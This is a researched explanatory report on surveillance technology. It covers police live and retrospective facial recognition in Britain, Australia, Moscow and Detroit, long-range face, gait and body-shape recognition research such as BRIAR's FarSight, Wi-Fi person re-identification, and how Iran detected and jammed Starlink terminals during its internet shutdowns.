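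A correct alert often leads to no arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. Fewer than half of those alerts led to an arrest. In Western Australia, 146 alerts, exactly half of the total, were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. In January 2026 the Met's cameras produced 200 alerts at 21 deployments, and two of the alerts were wrong. Officers made 112 arrests, recorded another outcome 23 times and took no action 65 times. The published table does not separate people whom officers checked and released from people they failed to reach.

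The number of arrests is also less certain than it looks. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that the Met told the High Court it made 801 arrests in 2025 "specifically as a result of LFR". That is well below the 962 for the year to September, even though the two periods mostly overlap and the Met held more deployments in calendar 2025. The larger number may include arrests that officers at the scene would have made anyway.

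### Officers beside the camera

Dana, the cyclist in the earlier example, had left the junction by the time anyone could respond to the alert. Police in London avoid this problem by putting officers next to the camera. An alert there gives both the person's identity and their location while they are a few metres from an officer who can arrest them.

In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture instead of on a van. Officers monitored the pictures remotely, but switched the cameras on only when colleagues were in the street. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 101 hours, or a little over 2 per cent of the six months. The rest of the time they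 were off and could not identify a wanted person who walked past.

Fixed cameras saved some labour. They freed the specialist vans for use elsewhere, and the Met said in January that the cameras had more than halved the average time to locate a wanted person, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. Officers still had to stop people, and one man of no fixed address tried to run before they arrested him. The Met plans to install more fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, again for use only with officers present.

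Even together, officers and cameras achieve little where few passers-by are wanted. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations in a trial that cost £320,000. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial produced one alert, which was wrong, and no arrests. Croydon's cameras scanned about 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests. Both forces used software from the Japanese company NEC, so the difference probably lay in the watchlists and the places. The railway police were looking for people wanted for serious offences. Croydon is a crime hotspot, and 61 per cent of the offences that led to arrests there were committed in Croydon.

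### The dispute over scanning everyone

For the police, live recognition greatly reduces the officer time needed to find people. Anya Proops, the Met's barrister, compared finding a wanted person in London to looking for stray needles in a dense haystack. The Met also credits the cameras with preventing crime, which fell 10.5 per cent in the Croydon pilot area compared with the same months a year earlier. Without data from a similar area that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of the fall they caused. The Met's claim that 85 per cent of Londoners support the technology comes from questions about particular uses, such as finding violent criminals. Four in five supported its use in general.

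Civil liberties groups object to the scanning itself, however accurate it is. Jasleen Chaggar, a legal officer at Big Brother Watch, argues in the group's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* that it makes every passer-by a suspect who must prove they are not wanted by the police. The police say they immediately delete the template of anyone who doesn't match. Western Australia's information commissioner does not accept that this takes the scan outside privacy law, because holding sensitive information for even a very short time still counts as collecting it and brings legal duties (OIC WA, 2026).

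In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. SW Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. Brothers can look alike to people as well as to software, but the human check should have corrected the mistake quickly once he showed those documents.

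Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court and lost in April 2026. They argued that its policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judges found that the policy limited those choices enough, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). The policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or when police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be there. It also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

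The ruling is narrower than either side's argument. The claimants did not argue that live recognition was unlawful in principle or ask the court to decide whether it was proportionate. The judges therefore did not weigh 3 million scans against 962 arrests, and they refused expert evidence on how well the cameras work. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions open, including how the police should use cameras at protests. The Met first used them at a protest in May 2026, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march, citing intelligence about a threat from someone attending.

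Parliament may settle more than the court did. The government plans to regulate police face recognition in its Police Reform Bill and create a regulator that can pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

### People on no watchlist, and Moscow's cameras

The British Transport Police said at the start of their trial that the system cannot identify anyone who is not on a watchlist, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*. This is correct because a template contains no name, and the software can attach one only by finding a similar template that somebody has already labelled. For a person who is not on the list, the system has only a set of numbers, which it then deletes. Someone living on cash in London, with no phone and no police record, is therefore anonymous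 to these cameras.

That protection depends on which pictures the police may search. The British government has said it will consider giving them access to passport and driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Russia already has a large central collection of faces, the Unified Biometric System. The head of a Russian face recognition company says in Biometric Update's *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life* that 68.5 million people have registered in it. One reason to register is convenience, since passengers on Moscow's public transport can pay by showing their faces. They made 31 million trips this way in the first half of 2026.

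A search of 68.5 million records would cover about 4,000 times as many entries as London's watchlist. If each comparison had the same risk of error as in London, about one face in 75 would match a stranger's record. Most people in such a collection would also match their own record, usually with a higher score, so the software could often pick the right name. The errors would mainly affect people who are not in the collection, such as foreign visitors and those who declined to register, because they have no record of their own to score higher than a stranger's.

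The larger change is that police can choose whom to identify after an event. A watchlist requires them to choose before the person walks past. With stored video and a whole population's photographs, they can, for example, take footage of a demonstration and ask for the names of everyone in it. Infobae's *Vigilancia centralizada* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that Moscow's network of about 300,000 cameras can identify government critics after they have gathered. Russia's interior ministry told Biometric Update that all use of biometric databases follows the law. Neither article shows that Moscow's police compare every passer-by with all 68.5 million records.

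Police used an ordinary list in at least one large operation in the Moscow metro. In August 2026 they detained about 140 foreigners there. The migration service, quoted in Радио Азаттык's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*, said the detainees had broken migration rules and were on a state register. Аргументы Недели's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026) credits face recognition and says the raid took a few hours. Officers still had to take each detainee to a police station. A metro suits this kind of search because everyone passes through a few narrow entrances and police can wait beyond them.

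The cameras also affect people whom nobody stops. In March, Vlad, a 28-year-old photographer, received an order through a government app to attend a military medical examination and was told he could not leave Russia until he complied. The cameras played no part in that restriction, but he stopped taking the metro because he feared a camera would lead the police to him. His fear fits the earlier claim that surveillance can work by making people restrain themselves. The effect was limited, since he had given up the metro but had still not gone to the army when he spoke.

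Police may have to correct such a network's errors in person. In April, cameras at a railway station in St Petersburg misidentified a Russian rock musician as a wanted Ukrainian public figure. Police examined his face and pulled his hair to make sure it wasn't a wig, then released him.

### Covered faces

When a mask or veil covers part of the face, the software can sometimes match the eyes and forehead alone, but it makes more errors. Some governments have made it illegal to cover the face in certain places. France has banned face-covering veils in public since 2011, after a debate that was more about religion and equality than about cameras. In England and Wales, police with special authorisation for an area can require people there to remove coverings worn to hide their identity. Hong Kong's government banned masks at protests in October 2019, when demonstrators feared that cameras would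 identify them.

Such a law gives officers a reason to stop someone without knowing who they are. Police can detect the covering instead of the face, and then ask for a name. A covered face, like a silent phone, is a useful clue only when it is rare. In Hong Kong, thousands of people marched in masks soon after the ban, too many for the police to stop each one, and within a year the government was requiring masks in public because of Covid-19.

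A covering also hides only the face. Rédoine Faïd wore a burqa during the manhunt for him, but police noticed that the wearer was built like a man. Some software is likewise designed to recognise people at a distance by their walk and body shape.

### Arrests after a search of old pictures

The worst known errors in police face recognition have come from retrospective searches, in which investigators try to identify an unknown person from a picture. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours. Three years later the same force wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff,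 who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant.

Live alerts and retrospective searches use similar software but fail in different ways. A live system compares a passer-by with a known photograph and should alert only if the score is above a threshold. A retrospective search typically returns a list of the closest candidates. If the real thief isn't in the database, the list contains only innocent people who look like him. Showing one of them to a witness is a poor test, because the software has already chosen that person for the resemblance. The police also had nobody at the shop to compare with the picture, and they had committed to arresting Williams before they met him at his home. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

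British police make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes an official inspection which found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match does not meet the legal standard for identifying someone, but about a third of officers in a related survey were wrong or unsure about this. The information regulator's audit of the Met found problems with both live and retrospective face recognition, but all three of its urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

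A retrospective search needs no officers near the camera, so police can run one on footage from any street at any hour. The search gives them a name and perhaps an old address, which was enough to find Williams, who was living an ordinary life at home. The courts had known the name of the man at the Notting Hill Carnival for ten years, but he had no fixed address, so police needed someone nearby when he walked past.

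## Recognising people at a distance by face, gait and body shape

London's cameras can recognise a passer-by only if they get a clear picture of the face. Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a US research programme, set out to recognise people from much further away. It began in November 2021 under IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), many of these agencies need to identify people from 300 metres or more, or from above, using watchtowers and drones. The intended uses include counterterrorism, border security and protecting troops.

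At long range a face may be only a blur, so BRIAR's teams combined face, gait and body shape recognition. In principle, gait and body shape could identify someone who has left their phone at home and covered their face.

The teams needed recordings of known people at long range. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme recorded 1,760 volunteers, each in two sets of clothing. Indoors, staff took passport-style photographs and filmed the volunteers walking. Most then went outside, where cameras on the ground, roofs and drones filmed them from up to 1,000 metres away. They wandered about, pretended to take phone calls, stacked boxes and carried a weighted backpack. Some visited a mock street, where they could buy snacks with fake money. Taking part could last four hours. During one winter session near Chicago, cold and snow damaged some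 of the equipment.

These volunteers had no reason to hide. Those in the two most recent collections that Jager and colleagues describe were also overwhelmingly white, so the results may not hold for other populations.

### From a distant video to a match

Michigan State University, one of BRIAR's two main contractors, built a system called FarSight with researchers at other universities. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

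FarSight first uses a program to find the people in a video and draw boxes around their bodies and faces. This program sometimes misclassified traffic cones as people, so the team added a second one, and FarSight keeps a box only if the second program also detects a person there. A tracker then links each person's boxes from frame to frame into a single track. When two people cross paths, the tracker can swap their labels, and later stages would then analyse a mixture of two people's walks. To prevent this, FarSight stores samples of each person's appearance and uses them to restore the right labels.

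The next stage corrects for air turbulence. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by different amounts, which makes a distant face shimmer and blur. Since each frame is distorted differently, a neural network can combine several frames into a clearer face. But the network may invent details that make the person look like someone else, so the team trained it to help a face recognition program as well as to produce a sharp picture. They also added a filter that skips the correction when it is unlikely to help. In an earlier version of the test, correction only slightly reduced the share of people that face recognition missed, from 52.4 to 49.9 per cent.

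FarSight then makes three templates for each person. The face template has 512 numbers, the body shape template 2,048 and the gait template 8,192. The team trained the body shape program using a model that connects pictures with words, and contrasting descriptions such as "long torso" and "short torso". Because these describe the body, they should still apply when someone changes clothes. The three templates together take up about 41 kilobytes, so templates for a million people would fit in 41 gigabytes, less than many phones can store.

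Finally, FarSight fuses the evidence. It compares each template with the matching one for everybody on a list, which gives three scores per person. How much the face should count depends on how good the picture is, so the system estimates a face quality *w* between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the calculation is

final score = *w* × (a score that favours the face) + (1 − *w*) × (a score that favours gait and body shape)

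Suppose the face-based score is 0.3 and the other is 0.8. If the face is blurred and *w* is 0.2, the final score is 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70. If the face is sharp and *w* is 0.9, the final score is 0.35, because a clear picture of a face that doesn't match is strong evidence against the match. In the earlier version of the test, this method had a miss rate of 42.9 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for a simpler way of combining the scores, which is a bigger gain than the turbulence correction achieved.

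From start to finish, FarSight processes about seven frames of ordinary high-definition video a second. Most cameras record 25 or 30, so it would fall behind a live camera unless it skipped frames or had more computing power.

### How software describes a walk

*RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps used in most gait recognition. One program turns the person in each video frame into a silhouette, a white shape on a black background. A second program learns which features of the moving shape stay the same for one person and differ between people. The silhouette removes colours and background, which would be an easy but unreliable way to tell people apart.

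Reducing a person to a silhouette also removes a lot of useful information. When one leg passes behind the other, it disappears, and most of the picture is plain black or white. A long coat changes the outline as much as a different body would. Some programs instead estimate the positions of the joints and track the resulting stick figure. Clothes affect the stick figure less, but it leaves out the shape of the body.

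Any mistake in extracting a person's silhouette carries over into the recognition step. Sayera and colleagues damaged videos in 15 ways before extracting the silhouettes. Blur, compression and objects blocking the view did the most harm, while simulated fog, rain and snow did less because the outline of the body survived. This is a problem for long-range cameras, whose pictures are often blurred.

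FarSight uses a large vision model, a neural network that has learned general visual features from a huge number of pictures. The model divides a person's image into small patches and describes each with a list of numbers. Further layers remove the background, extract the body's shape and smooth away fine texture such as the pattern on a shirt. After the team adopted this method, matching by gait alone placed the right person among the top 20 candidates in 93.2 per cent of searches with visible faces, up from 49.5 per cent in the first version of FarSight.

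### What FarSight found and missed

The main test of FarSight used 424 volunteers whose recordings the team had not used for training. The testers split them between two lists and added to each 675 distractors, who did not appear in the distant videos. Each search compared one person's video with the roughly 880 people on a list. The videos were filmed from long distances, up to 1,000 metres, or from raised cameras and drones. The results combine all of these videos, so they do not show how well FarSight works at 1,000 metres.

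| Evidence used | Right person in top 20, face visible | Missed in open search, face visible | Right person in top 20, face unusable | Missed in open search, face unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 95.5% | 44.9% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

A face counted as visible if the head was at least 20 pixels high. It was unusable if something covered it or the image quality was too poor.

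Using face, gait and body shape together, with the face visible, FarSight put the right person in the top 20 in 95.5 per cent of searches, but it missed 44.9 per cent of people in an open search. The two figures measure different things. In the top-20 test, the person in the video is always on the list, so the software only ranks everyone and doesn't have to determine whether a match is good enough. It succeeds if the right name is among the first 20, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

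In an open search, the person may be a stranger who is not on the list, so the software needs a minimum score for declaring a match. Liu and colleagues set this threshold so that 1 per cent of strangers would wrongly match somebody. Suppose a woman's video scores 0.7 against her own record and higher against three other people's. Her record ranks fourth, so the top-20 test counts the search as a success. But if one stranger in 100 scores at least 0.9 against someone on the list, the threshold has to be 0.9, and the open search misses her.

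The threshold for an open search has to be high because each stranger is compared with about 880 people and could resemble any of them. In one-to-one checks, where the software only decides whether two recordings show the same person, FarSight accepted 83.1 per cent of true pairs when faces were visible, at a threshold that let through 0.1 per cent of false pairs. If the comparisons were independent, a stranger checked against 880 people at that threshold would match at least one of them about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 0.59). Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a false match rate of about 1 in 88,000 per comparison. In the examples that Liu and colleagues publish, the threshold rises from 0.79 for a one-to-one check to 1.16 for an open search.

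The table also shows that, when faces were visible, gait put the right person in the top 20 more often than the face did but missed more people in the open search. Gait seems to rule out most of the list without singling out one person. Faces are probably less consistent evidence, since a good picture can nearly settle who someone is and a bad one helps very little.

Gait is therefore better suited to giving an investigator a shortlist than to sending automatic alerts. But the shortlist would grow with the number of people searched. The top 20 of 880 is about 2.3 per cent, and the same share of a watchlist as long as London's would be roughly 420 people. Checking a match would also be harder. Officers in London compare two pictures of a face, but if the face is hidden, they would have to judge whether two people walk alike.

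A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is very high for automatic alerts. It is about 3,000 times the rate on London's streets, and would produce about 10,000 wrong alerts a day in the imaginary city with a million passers-by. Liu and colleagues do not give a miss rate for a threshold as strict as London's, but it would be higher than 44.9 per cent. Covering the face makes identification much less likely but does not prevent it, since FarSight still found 31 per cent of people whose faces were unusable.

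FarSight did better in a 2025 evaluation of face recognition in video by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Liu and colleagues report that it missed 32 per cent of people at the same false-positive rate, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent and the other main BRIAR team's system missed 54 per cent. The NIST test used a different set of reference pictures, with one frontal photograph for each person, so the fall from 44.9 to 32 per cent does not show that FarSight had improved. Liu and colleagues say this set often gives better results because it includes high-quality pictures similar to police mugshots. A government that already has good photographs of the people it is looking for may therefore gain more from long-range cameras than the main test suggests.

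### Seventy people at 100 metres

Few researchers can use BRIAR's recordings, because access requires the US government's approval. A Swiss team has made a smaller dataset for public use, with some funding from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people in two outdoor sessions several weeks apart. Each person first recorded a 15-second video of their face on a phone, as a traveller might do before reaching a border. Cameras at ground level and on the third floor of a building then filmed them from up to 100 metres away.

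With a zoom lens, the best face recognition program failed to match only 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of people, depending on how many pictures from the phone it could use. Faces were about 210 pixels wide with zoom and about 18 pixels wide without it, which left only four pixels between the pupils.

From the ground floor, the best programs could still match about 80 per cent of the unzoomed faces, but only by combining 40 video frames with ten reference pictures. From the third floor, the programs were wrong between 37 and 44 per cent of the time when Komaty and colleagues set the threshold so that false matches and missed matches were equally common. Guessing would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. These results suggest that recognising a face at 100 metres depends more on the lens than on the software. However, a zoom lens covers only a small area, so somebody or something has to point it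 at the right person first.

Gait recognition did not make up for the missing detail. In the best average result, the program's first choice was correct in 28.7 per cent of searches. Guessing among 70 people would be right 1.4 per cent of the time, so the walks did contain some identifying information. The test was demanding because the programs always had to match walks in different directions relative to the camera, and the team moved the ground-floor camera between sessions.

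The worst gait program was BiggerGait, a successor to the method in FarSight. When people walked normally, its top match was correct 8.8 per cent of the time from the third floor and 3.2 per cent from the ground. FarSight's figure was 93.2 per cent, but that counted a correct match anywhere in its top 20, and its developers had trained it on 3,194 other people from BRIAR's own recordings. Komaty and colleagues used programs that other researchers had trained elsewhere, mostly on footage from much shorter distances. A police force that bought gait software and used it on a new street would be closer to their situation than to FarSight's, unless it first collected its own training data.

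### Why scores reach 90 per cent at close range

Other recent gait programs have much higher scores. In *MHRGait*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 90.0 per cent on CCPG, which contains footage of 200 people in several outfits. Their program combines silhouettes with 184 numbers per frame that describe how the body and hands are bent. Without the silhouettes, adding the numbers for the hands to those for the rest of the body raised accuracy from 55.5 to 68.2 per cent.

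The high scores partly reflect real progress in separating a person's movement from their clothes, but they also come from favourable conditions. The cameras are close, the right person is always on the list, and the developers train the program on other people from the same collection, so it can adapt to those cameras and to the kinds of clothes in the recordings.

Scores also depend on the rules of the test. Duan and colleagues report a score of 83.3 per cent on the CCPG collection for DeepGaitV2, an older silhouette program. *BarbieGait* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.9 per cent for the same program and collection, because it uses different rules for the comparison.

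Accuracy usually falls when researchers train a program on one collection and test it on another. In Lin, Huang and colleagues' *DPAGait* (2026), a program scored 86.4 per cent on CCPG after training on it. The researchers then trained it on Gait3D, a collection from 39 surveillance cameras, and tested it on CCPG again. It recognised 83.8 per cent of people when only their bags had changed, but 15.0 per cent when they had changed all their clothes. Gait3D does not record the same people in different outfits, so training on it did not teach the program to ignore clothing, and the program apparently learned to recognise outfits as well as walks.

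Training on changes of clothing helps only partly. Duan and colleagues trained their program on CCPG and tested it on SUSTech1K, a collection of outdoor recordings. It was right 66.5 per cent of the time overall, and 56.5 per cent when people had changed clothes. Even when trained and tested on the same collection, it scored only 41.6 per cent on CCGR-MINI, a harder test that combines several changes at once.

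Real gait collections contain few outfits per person, so Cai and colleagues recorded the walks of 521 people and transferred each walk to a virtual figure, which they dressed in 100 different outfits. They measured the thickness of the clothes by how much they enlarged the silhouette. Their best silhouette program was right 90.7 per cent of the time with the thinnest clothes in the test and 68.5 per cent with the thickest, so a program that recognises people well in summer may do much worse in winter.

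The artificial figures also let researchers measure how much imperfect silhouettes reduce accuracy. DeepGaitV2 was right 91.2 per cent of the time with perfect silhouettes taken directly from the computer graphics, but only 67.7 per cent of the time with silhouettes that ordinary software had extracted from the pictures. The virtual cameras were only four metres away, so the silhouettes would probably be worse at 100 metres.

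A result of 90 per cent therefore shows that software can often recognise people in new clothes when it has clear video and suitable training data. None of these three papers tests whether it can do so at BRIAR's distances.

### Recognising bodies through Wi-Fi

Cameras need a clear line of sight, but Wi-Fi signals pass through many walls. The Wi-Fi sniffers in Xinjiang detected phones and computers, so they could not detect a person who carried neither. Another technique uses the body's effect on the signals between a router and other Wi-Fi equipment. *Wi-Fi Passive Person Re-Identification based on Channel State Information* (2019) explains that anyone present or moving between a transmitter and a receiver changes the signal that arrives.

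Wi-Fi equipment already measures these changes so that it can correct for them. The measurements, called channel state information, describe how the signal has weakened, scattered and bounced off objects. A person's size, shape and movement affect them. A neural network can turn a series of these measurements into a template, much as FarSight does with video, and compare it with earlier templates.

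Newer equipment also sends a compressed version of the measurements back to the router to help it aim its signal. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) points out that this feedback is unencrypted even when the network's traffic is encrypted, so ordinary Wi-Fi devices nearby can receive it. The paper mainly examines systems that use Wi-Fi measurements to confirm who someone is. It shows that an attacker could use the feedback to imitate a legitimate user's signal, so a Wi-Fi match may be weak proof of identity when someone has a reason to forge it.

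Mao, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Time-Frequency Analysis of Variable-Length WiFi CSI Signals for Person Re-Identification* that their program's first choice was the right person 98.13 per cent of the time on recordings they had collected themselves. In *WhoFi*, Avola, Emam and colleagues (2025) at La Sapienza University in Rome used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They describe its results on NTU-Fi, an existing collection of recordings, as competitive with other leading methods.

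These scores are closer to FarSight's top-20 result than to its open search, because they measure how well a program ranks people already in the collection. They do not show how often it would mistake a visitor for a resident. Moving a sofa or opening a door also changes the paths that Wi-Fi signals take, and several people in a room affect the signals at the same time, which are problems that cameras largely avoid. As with gait, a program may do much worse outside the building where researchers trained it.

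Detecting a person is easier than identifying one. A receiver that cannot tell two people apart may still detect someone moving in a flat that is supposed to be empty. Police could use that to decide when to knock, and then identify the person in the ordinary way.

Many Wi-Fi papers, including those by Mao and Avola and their colleagues, aim at "re-identification", which means recognising that the same person has appeared again. This does not require establishing who the person is.

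### Where the first recording comes from

Enrolment connects a template to a name. A system enrols someone by recording their face, walk or effect on Wi-Fi signals when somebody knows who they are. In BRIAR's tests, the staff knew which volunteer was in each recording, although they labelled the recordings with numbers to protect the volunteers' privacy. Every accuracy figure for naming a person depends on enrolment having already been done.

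For faces, governments did much of it long ago, when they issued passports and driving licences or photographed people in custody. Few people have ever given an official a video of their walk. The government has a photograph of Dana, the cyclist in the earlier example. FarSight could compare it with her face, but a portrait contains no information about how she walks. (It would have little use for her gait while she was on a bicycle anyway.)

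Komaty and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed their border test. Travellers registering remotely can film their own faces on a phone, but the researchers considered it impractical for them to make a good recording of their own walk. The researchers used ordinary surveillance footage as the reference instead, which is one reason the gait test was so hard.

A government could enrol people in a gait-recognition system without asking them. A camera at a station gate might recognise a passenger's face, or a card reader might record their name, while a second camera filmed them walking away. The system could then save their gait under that name and search for it in footage where their face is hidden. The police could do the same with anyone they stop and ask for identification. Saving a gait under the wrong name would be especially harmful, because each later match would appear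 to confirm it.

This would make a single identification much more valuable to the authorities. Somebody who normally avoids cameras might show their face once, at a hospital or a border, and be easier to recognise by their walk afterwards. It is less clear how long such a template would stay useful. The two sessions in Komaty and colleagues' test were only weeks apart, and injury or old age can change how a person walks.

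Software can also collect templates of people before it has their names. If it reliably recognised the same unknown walker in the same place each week, officers could wait there and ask for the person's name. At the present accuracy of gait programs, officers would often stop the wrong person.

### Reaching someone a kilometre away

Police in London put officers beside the camera, so they can usually reach the subject of an alert in seconds. But if a camera recognises someone from 1,000 metres away, an officer beside it would need about 12 minutes to walk to them. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would take 72 seconds, during which the person could walk about 100 metres.

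Distance does help the police in one way, because a distant camera on a roof or a drone can often keep someone in view for longer than a camera at a street corner. While the person stays in view, police can direct officers to them without the system having to recognise them again. The tracker only has to follow the same body from frame to frame. If the person enters a building or disappears into a crowd, the system has to recognise them again when they come out, and it can make the same errors as before.

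## Satellite terminals and mesh phones during Iran's internet shutdowns

Desmarais reports in *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* that nearly all of Iran's internet traffic passes through one point that the government controls, so officials can cut off the whole country almost at once. They did so on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, and again after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Sending a video abroad then required equipment that did not depend on an Iranian network, mainly Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Phone apps that form a mesh network could carry messages over short distances.

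Satellite terminals and mesh phones leave no record with an Iranian phone or internet company. But unlike the handwritten notes Dana carried on her bicycle, they transmit radio signals, which a receiver can detect if it is close enough.

### From smuggled dishes to a wartime crime

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box, or a laptop for the mobile version, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Starlink faces high-profile security test in Iran crackdown*. It exchanges signals with satellites about 550 kilometres up, and a router shares the connection over Wi-Fi. Activists began smuggling terminals into Iran in 2022, helped by an exemption from US sanctions. That December, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, Musk wrote that nearly 100 were active in the country. By January 2025, an Iranian trade association had counted at least 30,000 subscriptions serving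 more than 100,000 people, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Iranian security forces said most of the equipment crossed the mountains from Iraq's Kurdish region, where couriers who once carried cigarettes or fuel now strapped dishes under blankets. A terminal cost about $3,000 on the black market, which is a lot for one household, but one rooftop dish could supply Wi-Fi to a whole block.

Iran's parliament banned Starlink after the country's 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. Owning a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years. Courts can impose the death penalty if they treat the use of a terminal as espionage.

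During the January blackout, SpaceX stopped charging Iranians for Starlink. Amnesty International verified dozens of videos from the protests, some showing people Iranian forces had killed or injured, and believed almost all came from people with access to Starlink. So a fairly small number of dishes supplied much of the outside world's evidence. After the war began in February, Iran's internet traffic stayed at about 1 per cent of its usual level for more than a month, and the Intelligence Ministry warned that using Starlink in wartime carried "the severest penalties".

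### Why a dish is hard to find

A terminal has to transmit, since even opening a web page means sending a request to a satellite. *LEO-PNT With Starlink* (2023) analyses recordings of this signal. Each burst contains a synchronisation sequence, a short pattern repeated eight times in a row. Software can detect the bursts by comparing the incoming signal with a slightly delayed copy of itself, because the repeated pattern matches its delayed copy and random noise does not. This works even if the receiver is not tuned to exactly the right frequency. The paper's aim was satellite navigation, but the same repetition would help anyone looking for terminals.

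A detected Starlink signal should rarely be a false alarm. Nobody in Iran has a licence for Starlink, so almost any genuine signal comes from an illegal terminal, whereas a silent phone usually has an innocent explanation. The difficulty is getting close enough to receive the signal.

The terminal sends its signal in a narrow beam that follows a satellite across the sky, and only a little of the signal leaks sideways towards a receiver in the street. Because a signal weakens with the square of the distance, a receiver's range grows with the square root of the transmitted power. To use invented numbers, if a receiver can detect the main beam from 30 kilometres away and the sideways signal is 1,000 times weaker, its range for the sideways signal would be 30 ÷ √1,000, or just under 1 kilometre. Walls would reduce that further.

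A receiver with a range of 1 kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, so covering Tehran's roughly 700 square kilometres would take about 220 of them. If buildings cut the range to 100 metres, it would take about 22,000. Covering the whole of Iran would take more than 500,000 receivers even at the longer range. Police can drive a smaller number of receivers around, but these detect only terminals that are transmitting as the police pass.

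Officers have to narrow the search further by direction finding. Two receivers in different places each measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter should be near the point where the two lines cross. At 500 metres, an error of 3 degrees moves a line sideways by about 26 metres, which may be enough to send officers to the building next door. Signals also bounce off buildings, so a measured direction can lead to the wall that reflected the signal. Even an exact map position doesn't show which floor of a tower block the transmitter is on.

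The terminal's router also sends out radio signals in all directions. It regularly broadcasts its network's name and a hardware address, part of which normally identifies the manufacturer. A receiver in the street could pick up these broadcasts, as roadside readers can with devices in passing cars, but usually only from tens of metres away.

Police can also look for the dish, which needs a clear view of the sky. *You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Iranian authorities have used drones to find terminals, which they then confiscated. A drone above the rooftops can do this with a camera instead of a radio receiver, and image recognition software could in principle search its pictures for dishes.

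Russia has advertised a purpose-built detector called Kalinka. According to Firstpost, its developer claims that it can find both fixed and moving Starlink terminals, but says that its range depends on the terrain. Al Jundi's *Russia Unveils Advanced ‘Kalinka’ Electronic Warfare System* gives a range of up to 15 kilometres for unmanned boats and attributes this to radar. That figure is a poor guide to how Kalinka would perform in Tehran, because open water has no buildings to block a signal and a boat reflects radar whether or not it is transmitting.

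### Jamming and false GPS signals

A government can make Starlink much less useful by jamming it, which means broadcasting noise on the frequencies its terminals use. It does not need to find the terminals to do this. In some areas of Tehran, users lost up to 40 per cent of their packets, the small units of data sent over the internet. Filter.Watch, an Iranian internet rights group, concluded that the authorities were moving jammers between neighbourhoods.

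GPS spoofing means broadcasting false satellite navigation signals. A terminal uses GPS to find its location, which helps it aim its beam. In January the Iranian opposition activist Nariman Gharib published data from a terminal inside Iran (bne IntelliNews, *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows*, 2026). The terminal was receiving 18 GPS satellites clearly, but its software no longer treated them as reliable. Simple jamming would have left it with few or no satellites, so Gharib inferred that somebody was sending false signals.

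The terminal then fell back on less accurate ways of finding its position, and its beam pointed about 1 degree off target. It stayed connected but lost about 20 per cent of its packets, compared with less than 1 per cent in normal use, and recorded no stable second of connection in 24 minutes. At that rate of loss, a terminal must send each packet 1.25 times on average, or 1.67 times if the loss is 40 per cent. A video call cannot wait for the missing packets, but a text message can, and a video file might still get through slowly. For someone documenting a shooting, sending that file matters more than being able to make a call. Gharib's data come from one terminal, so they do not show how badly the interference affected others.

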